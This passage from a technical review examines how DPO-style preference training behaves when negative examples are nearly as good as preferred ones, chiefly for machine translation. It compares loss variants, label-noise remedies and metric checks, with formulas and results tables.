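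Edit distance did not predict displacement in these tests, so similar wording may be a poor guide to when it occurs. But the tests used separate chat answers, which seldom differ by only one or two words, so the results provide little evidence about translation pairs that do.

The number of pairs also matters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred output and similar answers, whereas updates from many pairs interfered with one another. Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur with only one pair if training continues, and that adding pairs can make it worse.

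A pair of nearly identical answers of equal quality would score badly on both CHES and DCRM, the score from Huang and Goyal. The two measures seem to conflict because DCRM favours pairs with few differences, but DCRM also requires a large quality gap.

#### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as preferred over other answers. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. The models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

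After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It also fell on prompts outside the training set. Lowering the probability of one refusal had made refusals in general less likely. Razin and colleagues found similar harm when they trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering requires just one pass of the model over the data, but it discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

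A similar problem may explain why preferring a 72B model's answers to a 32B model's left Geng and colleagues' model worse than before.

### Protecting the preferred output

Adding an SFT term is the simplest change to the loss. In the X-ALMA comparison, it raised DPO's COMET-22 score for translation out of English from 53.6 to 90.2, but BLEU remained three points below the SFT model's. The term raises the probability of the preferred output, but the loss still penalises the negative's wording. Adding the term also makes sense only if the preferred output is worth copying.

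Cho and colleagues found that the SFT term's weight is hard to choose. In their analysis, the loss behaved much like DPO at weights of 0.01 and 0.1, worked as intended at 1, and moved the model far from its reference at 10. Even with a good weight, long training can make the model imitate the preferred outputs too closely. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the SFT term pushed the preferred outputs' probabilities towards 100%.

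DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and others proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the preferred output falls below its starting probability. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the two implicit rewards, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty. While $\hat r_w$ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When $\hat r_w$ falls below zero, the upward push on the preferred output becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong relative to the downward push on the negative, or six times as strong with $\lambda=5$.

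This penalty keeps the preferred output's probability from falling below its starting point but gives no extra help in raising it above that point. Cho and colleagues show that the model can still minimise the loss by driving the negative's probability to zero. They propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the negative's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities. An even mixture is always at least half the negative's original probability, so pushing the negative towards zero soon does little to reduce the loss. They prove that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the preferred output keeps at least half its original probability.

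The table gives their results on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following, and the mathematics test GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. They also used ordinary chat and reasoning pairs rather than pairs in which the negative is a near-copy of the preferred output.

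### Weakening the push on similar negatives

X-ALMA's ARPO, short for adaptive-rejection preference optimisation, multiplies the negative's term in the CPO loss by a factor that shrinks as the outputs become more alike:

$$\tau=\min\big(e^{\eta z}-1,\;1\big),\qquad z=\left|\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $z$ is the difference between the outputs' average log-probabilities per token. Xu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1.5. If $z$ is 0.1, $\tau$ is $e^{0.15}-1$, or about 0.16. If $z$ is 0.5, the formula gives 1.12, which the cap reduces to 1, so the loss is the same as in ordinary CPO. The cap applies once $z$ reaches about 0.46.

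The push on the negative does not shrink by the same factor. Suppose both outputs have 40 tokens, with log-probabilities of −30 for the preferred output and −34 for the negative, so $z$ is 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, CPO gives this pair a weight of 0.40, and its contrastive term pushes the preferred output up and the negative down with a strength of 0.040 each. Under ARPO, treating $\tau$ as a constant, the weight rises to 0.92. For similar pairs like this one, ARPO therefore pushes the negative down less (0.015) but pushes the preferred output up more (0.092).

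ARPO had the highest score in every column of the X-ALMA table. For translation from English, its COMET-22 gain over SFT was 0.5 points, just under the 0.56 needed for 80% agreement with human judges, but COMET-22 rose in all 98 translation directions that Xu and colleagues tested. ARPO's extra calculation adds almost no compute, since training already computes both log-probabilities.

However, $z$ does not measure similarity of wording or meaning. Two entirely different translations can have the same average log-probability, and ARPO would then ignore a negative that might have been informative.

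The exact strength of the penalty may not matter much either. When Dragomir and colleagues translated from English to Romanian, standard ARPO scored 38.18 BLEU and 90.54 COMET, while ARPO with $\eta=0.1$ scored 38.29 and 90.63. At that setting, a $z$ of 0.5 gives a $\tau$ of only 0.05. Weakening the penalty this much lowered neither score, so the negatives may have contributed little in this translation direction.

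### Treating tokens differently

Most words in a near-perfect negative are right, so another approach is to adjust the loss token by token. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pairs that differ by a few tokens. Their task was to extract labelled records from clinical communication as JSON, a structured format whose many brackets and field names are shared by both versions. They made each negative by changing, deleting or adding one record in the correct output. About 60% of the pairs imitated confusions the model had shown on validation data, and the rest were based on ambiguities that experts had identified.

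These negatives were artificial, plausible and nearly perfect. After training on them with plain DPO, four of the six models had a lower F1 score for the main labels than their SFT versions, by up to 5.10 points. DPO-Positive scored higher than DPO in all six, but by only 0.05 to 1.48 points, and it remained below SFT in the same four.

TAB-PO adds an SFT loss on preferred tokens whose probability is below a threshold, so that training raises the probability of uncertain labels instead of brackets the model already predicts well. In all six models, its main label score was 1.28 to 6.57 points higher than SFT's. It adds two settings to tune, the threshold and the strength of the added loss. Fodeh and colleagues do not include DPO with an ordinary SFT term in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much selecting the tokens helped.

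Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, instead reduce the penalty on parts of the negative. For each token in it, they calculate the parameter change that would make the token more likely. They compare this change with the one that would raise the paired preferred output, and with the average for preferred outputs across the data set. If the token's change closely matches either of them, penalising the token would undo something useful, so it gets a smaller weight:

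$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the larger of the two similarity scores. The formula only produces weights between 0.27 and 0.73, so it reduces the penalty on every token, including the harmful ones. But random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the method's benefit came partly from how it distributed the weights across tokens.

Starting from the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model after SFT, the method averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks, against 41.02 for DPO. The advantage was much larger at low values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from its reference. At $\beta=0.002$, DPO lost almost all its performance, while the method reached 47.82. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method's default version scored 29.76, below both DPO at 33.26 and the SFT model at 31.47. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours,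 more than the 40 for a training run, though later runs can reuse the weights.

An approach that takes less compute is to ignore words that carry little information about which output is better. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes leaving the most common tokens out of the preference score. But leaving out every token the two outputs share can make results worse. In *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism intervention, removing shared tokens from both outputs lowered a sycophancy test score to 87.91, from 92.31 with the study's softer weighting, and made the answers longer and more repetitive.

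### A good answer to a different prompt

Some negatives are wrong only because they don't match the request, as when a user asks for two bullet points and the model writes three good ones. The negatives in Cohere's glossary pairs are similar. A model trained only to reject such outputs may also avoid them when another prompt calls for them.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds two preference pairs from an answer that meets only some of a prompt's requirements. The model first corrects the answer using a hint from a stronger model, and the corrected answer is preferred under the original prompt. The stronger model then writes a second prompt that the failed answer satisfies, and the failed answer is preferred under that prompt. The loss is ordinary DPO.

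Qwen3-4B was trained on 1,443 ordinary pairs, with or without 282 reversed ones. The implicit reward, which measures how training changed the model's preferences, was then computed on 146 held-out pairs of prompts, each with an original prompt and a new one. After ordinary DPO, it ranked the answers correctly for 99.3% of the original prompts but only 6.8% of the new ones. Adding the reversed pairs raised these figures to 100% and 62.3%.

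The implicit reward measures change from the starting model, so the 6.8% figure means that ordinary DPO nearly always moved the model towards the wrong answer under the second prompt. The model may still have given the right answer a higher probability in many cases. Even with the reversed pairs, the average margin was barely above zero.

Ordinary DPO did have visible drawbacks in use. On a multilingual test of three-turn conversations, it raised the first-turn score from 85.72 to 87.21 but lowered the third-turn score from 69.45 to 66.14. With reversed pairs, the third-turn score was 70.48. The average answer on an instruction-following test grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920 under ordinary DPO, but only to 2,565 with reversed pairs.

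The second prompt must match what the failed answer does. When Wang and colleagues reversed the broken requirements mechanically, accuracy under the new prompts reached only 32.9%, and adding 282 duplicate ordinary pairs left it at 6.8%. Building the data took about 2,500 calls to the stronger model. The method excludes factual errors, so it cannot help with a mistranslation that would be wrong under any truthful prompt.

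Hu and colleagues prove a related limit for DPO and many similar losses. If the starting model is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others, then under fairly mild assumptions, any solution that improves it on the second group must make it worse on the first. This happens because the loss applies the same pull towards the reference model on every prompt. Reversed pairs give DPO better information, but they don't remove this trade-off.

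### When both outputs are worse than the model's own

Sometimes developers want the preferred output's probability to fall. For example, translation companies often have human corrections of an old system's drafts. Their new system translates better than the corrected text in most respects, though the corrections may be better in one, such as style. Raising the corrections' probability would teach the new system to imitate worse translations.

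Researchers at Amazon address this problem in *StalePO*. Their loss has three parts. The first is almost the same as APO-down, which lowers both outputs but lowers the negative more. The second protects the model's own translation $y_b$, sampled before training, with the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

which is zero unless that translation becomes less likely than it was at the start. The third part adds up, over every position in an output, how far the model's predictions for the next token have moved from the reference model's. It discourages the model from concentrating its probability on a few tokens.

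The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 English–Hindi corrections and 10,000 English–Turkish ones. A language model checked each translation for seven kinds of fault. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of Hindi translations that passed.

| Training | Passed all seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
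| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Lowering both outputs | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Lowering both, protecting own translation | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| All three parts | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

Lowering the probability of both outputs helped little until the loss also protected the model's own translation. Adding the token-level part then doubled the gain. Professional translators found a similar overall improvement in Hindi, of 13.8 points, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points, mostly because of minor untranslated passages. In Turkish, the overall gain was 4.6 points and accuracy rose slightly, but only the language model checked those translations.

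The method requires a sample of the model's own output for each source sentence, and in Hindi it improved style but made translations somewhat less accurate. The researchers advise against using it when the preferred output is of the quality the model should learn to produce, because the method lowers the probability of that output too. It is therefore unsuitable for most of the near-perfect pairs in this section, where the preferred output is better than what the model would write.

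### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

Most prompts have many good answers, so a preferred output can lose probability without the model's outputs getting worse. If the preferred railway sentence falls from 10% to 6% while "The Prague train is leaving from platform 7 just for today" gains those four points, passengers are no worse off. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there despite it. Much of the BLEU lost under CPO may be harmless for the same reason.

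A small fall in likelihood may even help. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that slightly lower likelihood tended to make outputs more varied and improve performance in unfamiliar situations, although higher likelihood went with better recall of facts.

They identify two warning signs that the fall has gone too far, both based on the $k$ most likely next tokens. One is falling entropy among these tokens, which means the model is concentrating probability on fewer of them, much as squeezing predicts. The other is a fall in their combined probability, which means less likely tokens are gaining probability. Developers can track both during training without a human reference. Neither measures whether a fluent output has the right meaning, so a model moving from "No" to "Yes" could pass both checks, and developers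 would find the problem only by scoring its answers.

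## How can one be sure that the negative is really worse?

A noised copy is almost certainly worse than the text it came from. The label is less certain when the negative is near-perfect, because the two outputs may be equally good or the negative may even be better. For example, "Just for today, the train to Prague leaves from platform 7" is clearly better than a scrambled copy of itself, but two translators could well disagree about whether it is better than "The Prague train is leaving from platform 7 just for today".

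Label noise, which means that some pairs mark the wrong output as better, is different from noised text. The scrambled sentences in the CPO experiment were noised text with almost no label noise, while a data set of fluent, unedited translations can have a lot of it. A targeted edit partly avoids the trade-off between how good a negative is and how certain one can be that it is worse. Deleting "Just for" produces a near-perfect negative that is known to be worse, though changing "leaves" to "departs" would not.

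### What wrong labels cost

If labels are right 65% of the time, 65 of every 100 pairs push the model the right way and 35 push it the wrong way, a surplus of 30. At 95% the surplus is 90. For an error rate $\varepsilon$, the surplus as a share of all pairs is $1-2\varepsilon$. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step, so a wrong label then roughly cancels a right one on a similar pair.

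Noised pairs have a surplus close to 100. By this arithmetic, near-perfect pairs with 65% accurate labels are the better choice only if a model learns more than three times as much from each correctly labelled pair. That is possible, since natural negatives in the CPO experiment added nearly five times as much as noised ones to the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English, and that gain already included the effect of any wrong labels. However, KIWI-XXL had also helped to choose those labels, so the ratio may overstate the advantage of natural negatives.

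Errors are also more common in close pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model uncertain judgement by making the probability of a right label

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\omega}\right)$$

where $r^*$ is the true quality and $\omega$ sets how uncertain the judge is. With $\omega=1$, a quality gap of 0.62 gives 65% accuracy, and 95% accuracy needs a gap of 2.94, nearly five times as wide.

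### Letting a metric decide

*Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) checked metrics against expert judgement before using one to build MT-Pref, a set of 18,000 translation pairs. Five good systems translated 200 English sentences into German and 200 Chinese sentences into English, and one linguist per language pair scored every translation from 0 to 100. When two translations of the same sentence were compared, the linguists' scores were equal for about 10% of the English–German comparisons and 25% of the Chinese–English ones. In those cases it would be wrong to label either translation as worse.

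The best metric overall was the average of two sizes of XCOMET, but its rank correlation with the linguist's scores was only 0.33 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English. Its top-scoring translation was also rated best by the linguist for 47.0% of English–German sentences and 48.7% of Chinese–English ones. Ties make the second figure less impressive. Going by the published counts of top-rated translations, a random pick would have succeeded about 26% of the time for English–German and about 40% for Chinese–English. The average of XCOMET-XXL and KIWI-XXL, which was used to choose the pairs for the CPO experiment, did slightly worse, at 45.5% and 46.6%.

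Picking the best of five good translations is harder than ranking two that differ widely in quality. For MT-Pref, Agrawal and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of up to six translations, and an older system, NLLB-54B, supplied about 46% of the negatives. Those labels are probably more accurate than the test suggests, but nobody measured their accuracy directly. With only one linguist per language pair, it is also impossible to distinguish a metric's mistakes from that linguist's taste.

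A slightly better metric made little difference to training. After CPO on pairs chosen with the XCOMET average, TowerInstruct-7B scored 85.05 on COMET for translation from English, compared with 84.86 after training on pairs chosen with the combination from the CPO experiment. For translation into English, the scores were 83.14 and 83.15.

### Assuming that one source always wins

Xu and colleagues didn't use metrics to label the X-ALMA data because they planned to evaluate the model with those metrics. They acknowledged that always preferring the human reference might add noise, so they added the GPT-4o revisions to reduce it. They also kept the reference pairs, so any wrong labels remain but make up a smaller share of the data.

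The earlier comparison of ALMA with FLORES-200 references gives a rough idea of how often the assumption fails. If the metrics were right, "the reference wins" would be correct at most 27% to 40% of the time for translation into English, and the surplus would be negative. For translation from English, it would be correct 58% to 65% of the time. X-ALMA is a different model that covers many more languages, and the metrics make mistakes, so these figures don't estimate its label noise. But they make the assumption hard to defend without a check, particularly for translation into English.

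Geng and colleagues treated a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's, and they checked this rule against GPT-4o's judgements. The two agreed in 80.5% of their pairs of 3B and 1.5B answers. GPT-4o can also misjudge answers, and the paper cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. If GPT-4o agrees with people at the same rate, and its disagreements with them are unrelated to its disagreements with the size rule, the rule would match a person's choice in only about 59% of pairs. People also disagree with one another, so not all of the remaining 41% would be errors.

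Replacing the labels based on model size with GPT-4o's barely changed the trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks, which was 63.4 with the size-based labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. This fits Geng and colleagues' theory, in which labels only have to be right on average. The overall direction of the labels does matter, though. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained to prefer its own answers to a 3B model's, and fell from 63.9 to 63.2 when trained with every label reversed.

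### Fluent translations with something missing

Random errors in a metric partly cancel, but if the metric repeatedly favours one kind of mistake, the model will learn to make it. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a bias towards partial errors, meaning fluent translations that omit or invent part of the content. It used HalOmi, a benchmark in which people have marked omissions and hallucinations. For omissions, including the partial cases lowered the correlation with human labels from 0.66 to 0.54 for KIWI-XXL and from 0.73 to 0.62 for XCOMET. KIWI-XXL still scored partial omissions well below complete translations on average, at 36.1 against 64.3, so its failures are in ranking individual translations.

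In one of their examples, a German notice asks people to recycle only completely emptied containers. The base model's translation, "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", omits both "only" and "completely", yet KIWI-XXL gave it 69.38, compared with 45.48 for GPT-4o-mini's version, which keeps "only".

To correct the scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade how faithful each translation was to the source. They multiplied the KIWI-XXL score by 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match, and 0.1 for no match. In the recycling example, this lowers the base model's translation to 48.6 and leaves GPT-4o-mini's at 45.5, which removes most of the gap but still ranks the worse translation higher. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own version a full match, although that version also omits "completely". In the other two published examples, the correction reverses the order.

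The full method also combines the corrected score with the model's own average log-probability per token, whose weight grows during training. It makes four pairs from eight candidates, matching the best with the worst, the second-best with the second-worst and so on, and adds a loss for ranking the whole list. The table shows results for GemmaX2-28-9B, a translation model, on WMT23. Coverage is Gemini-2.0-Flash's estimate of how much of the source meaning the translation keeps.

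| Training | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| CPO, labels from KIWI-XXL | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| Full method | 97.87 | 89.67 |
| Without the faithfulness correction | 96.99 | 89.28 |
| Without the model's own log-probability | 97.06 | 89.24 |
| With one pair per sentence | 97.42 | 89.16 |
| Without the ranking loss | 97.15 | 89.19 |

Without the correction, coverage was slightly lower than with ordinary CPO, so the other parts did not improve faithfulness by themselves. The correction added 0.88 points of coverage but only 0.39 on XCOMET, well under the 1.24 needed for 80% agreement with human judges. Training and evaluation both relied on a language model to assess faithfulness, so part of the coverage gain could be metric interference, even though the models were different.

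Human evaluators rated each system's translations of 450 test items, chosen to include difficult cases. They judged 89.1% of the full method's translations completely faithful, compared with 72.7% for the untrained model. They did not rate ordinary CPO or the version without the correction, so their ratings support the full method but don't show whether the relabelling itself helped.

### Training on labels known to be wrong

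Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels by flipping labels on purpose. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) did this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, using 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare DPO with four methods designed to handle wrong labels.

Robust DPO corrects the loss for a known flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula as

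$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The numerator subtracts the expected effect of the flipped pairs, and the denominator is the surplus described earlier. At a flip rate of 50%, the surplus is zero, so there is nothing to learn. The *Guide* puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, but Im and Li cite estimates above 25% for Anthropic-HH.

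Conservative DPO also uses a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, but it softens every label by adding the reversed loss with weight $\varepsilon$ rather than subtracting it.

The other two methods assess each pair separately, using the model being trained. PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates whether a pair's label is correct, is reversed or should be a tie, and mixes three losses accordingly. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, leaves a pair alone unless the model clearly contradicts its label, in which case it down-weights or reverses the pair. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model.

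| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Conservative DPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Wrong labels substantially hurt DPO. Robust DPO used the known flip rate to repair some of the damage, while conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate. The two pair-by-pair methods withstood the wrong labels much better. They also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, perhaps because UltraFeedback already contained errors, or because the methods help for some other reason. RW-DPO was poor at finding the flipped pairs, flagging about 30% of them and 11% to 13% of the others.

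These methods may suit near-perfect negatives less well. The flips were random, whereas real errors are concentrated in close pairs. Both methods also treat the model's disagreement with a label as evidence against the label, although a natural negative is useful precisely when it corrects something the model gets wrong. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably a flip can be detected from a single label. If the true strength of preference, $d$, is known and a flip is as likely as not, even the best possible test errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is 27% at $d=1$ and 5% at $d=3$, so close pairs need more than one judgement.

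Ties also do harm. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equal score, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. But PLC-DPO's estimate of a tie only weakly tracked human opinion, averaging 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called ties.

In the theory of Im and Li, the damage done by wrong labels depends on how clearly the model's internal representations separate the cases that call for opposite answers. If the separation is clear and the data set is large, error stays near zero until the share of flipped labels, $\varepsilon$, approaches one half. With poor separation, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, a factor that increases ninefold between 5% and 35% wrong labels. Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, which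 had to tell statements that fit a certain attitude from statements that don't, were consistent with this: when the attitude was better separated, more flips were needed to lower the model's accuracy. The theory covers one-token answers, and the experiments measured ranking accuracy rather than the quality of generated text. By analogy, a translation missing one small detail seems closer to the poorly separated case.

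### Checks before training

The easiest check is to require a minimum score gap. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs whose KIWI-XXL scores were less than two points apart. This removes many pairs whose ranking is close to chance, but a high threshold also removes the near-perfect negatives that the data set may have been built to supply. It also doesn't protect against a consistent bias, since the recycling example had a gap of 24 points in the wrong direction.

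Agreement between independent judges is more useful. Suppose two judges are each right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 pairs, both are right on about 42 and both wrong on about 12. Keeping only those 54 raises label accuracy from 65% to about 78%. Correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 30, because either judge alone would have been right on about half of the discarded pairs. XCOMET and KIWI-XXL aren't independent, because they come from the same family and partial omissions lowered both metrics' correlation with human labels by about 11 points. A neural metric combined with a language model that checks specifically for omissions would be better, although they may share some errors too.

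Having people judge a sample of pairs shows whether the automatic labels can be trusted. The sample should come from the close pairs, where the labels are most doubtful. Linguists working for Agrawal and colleagues needed 10 to 11 hours for 1,000 ratings, so 200 pairs, or 400 ratings, would take one person a little over four hours. If the labels were right for 65% of those pairs, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish the result from guessing. Reviewers should be allowed to call a tie, and a second person should repeat part of the sample to show how much reviewers disagree. If labels in the closest band are right little more than half the time, the minimum gap can be raised to exclude that band with almost no loss of surplus.
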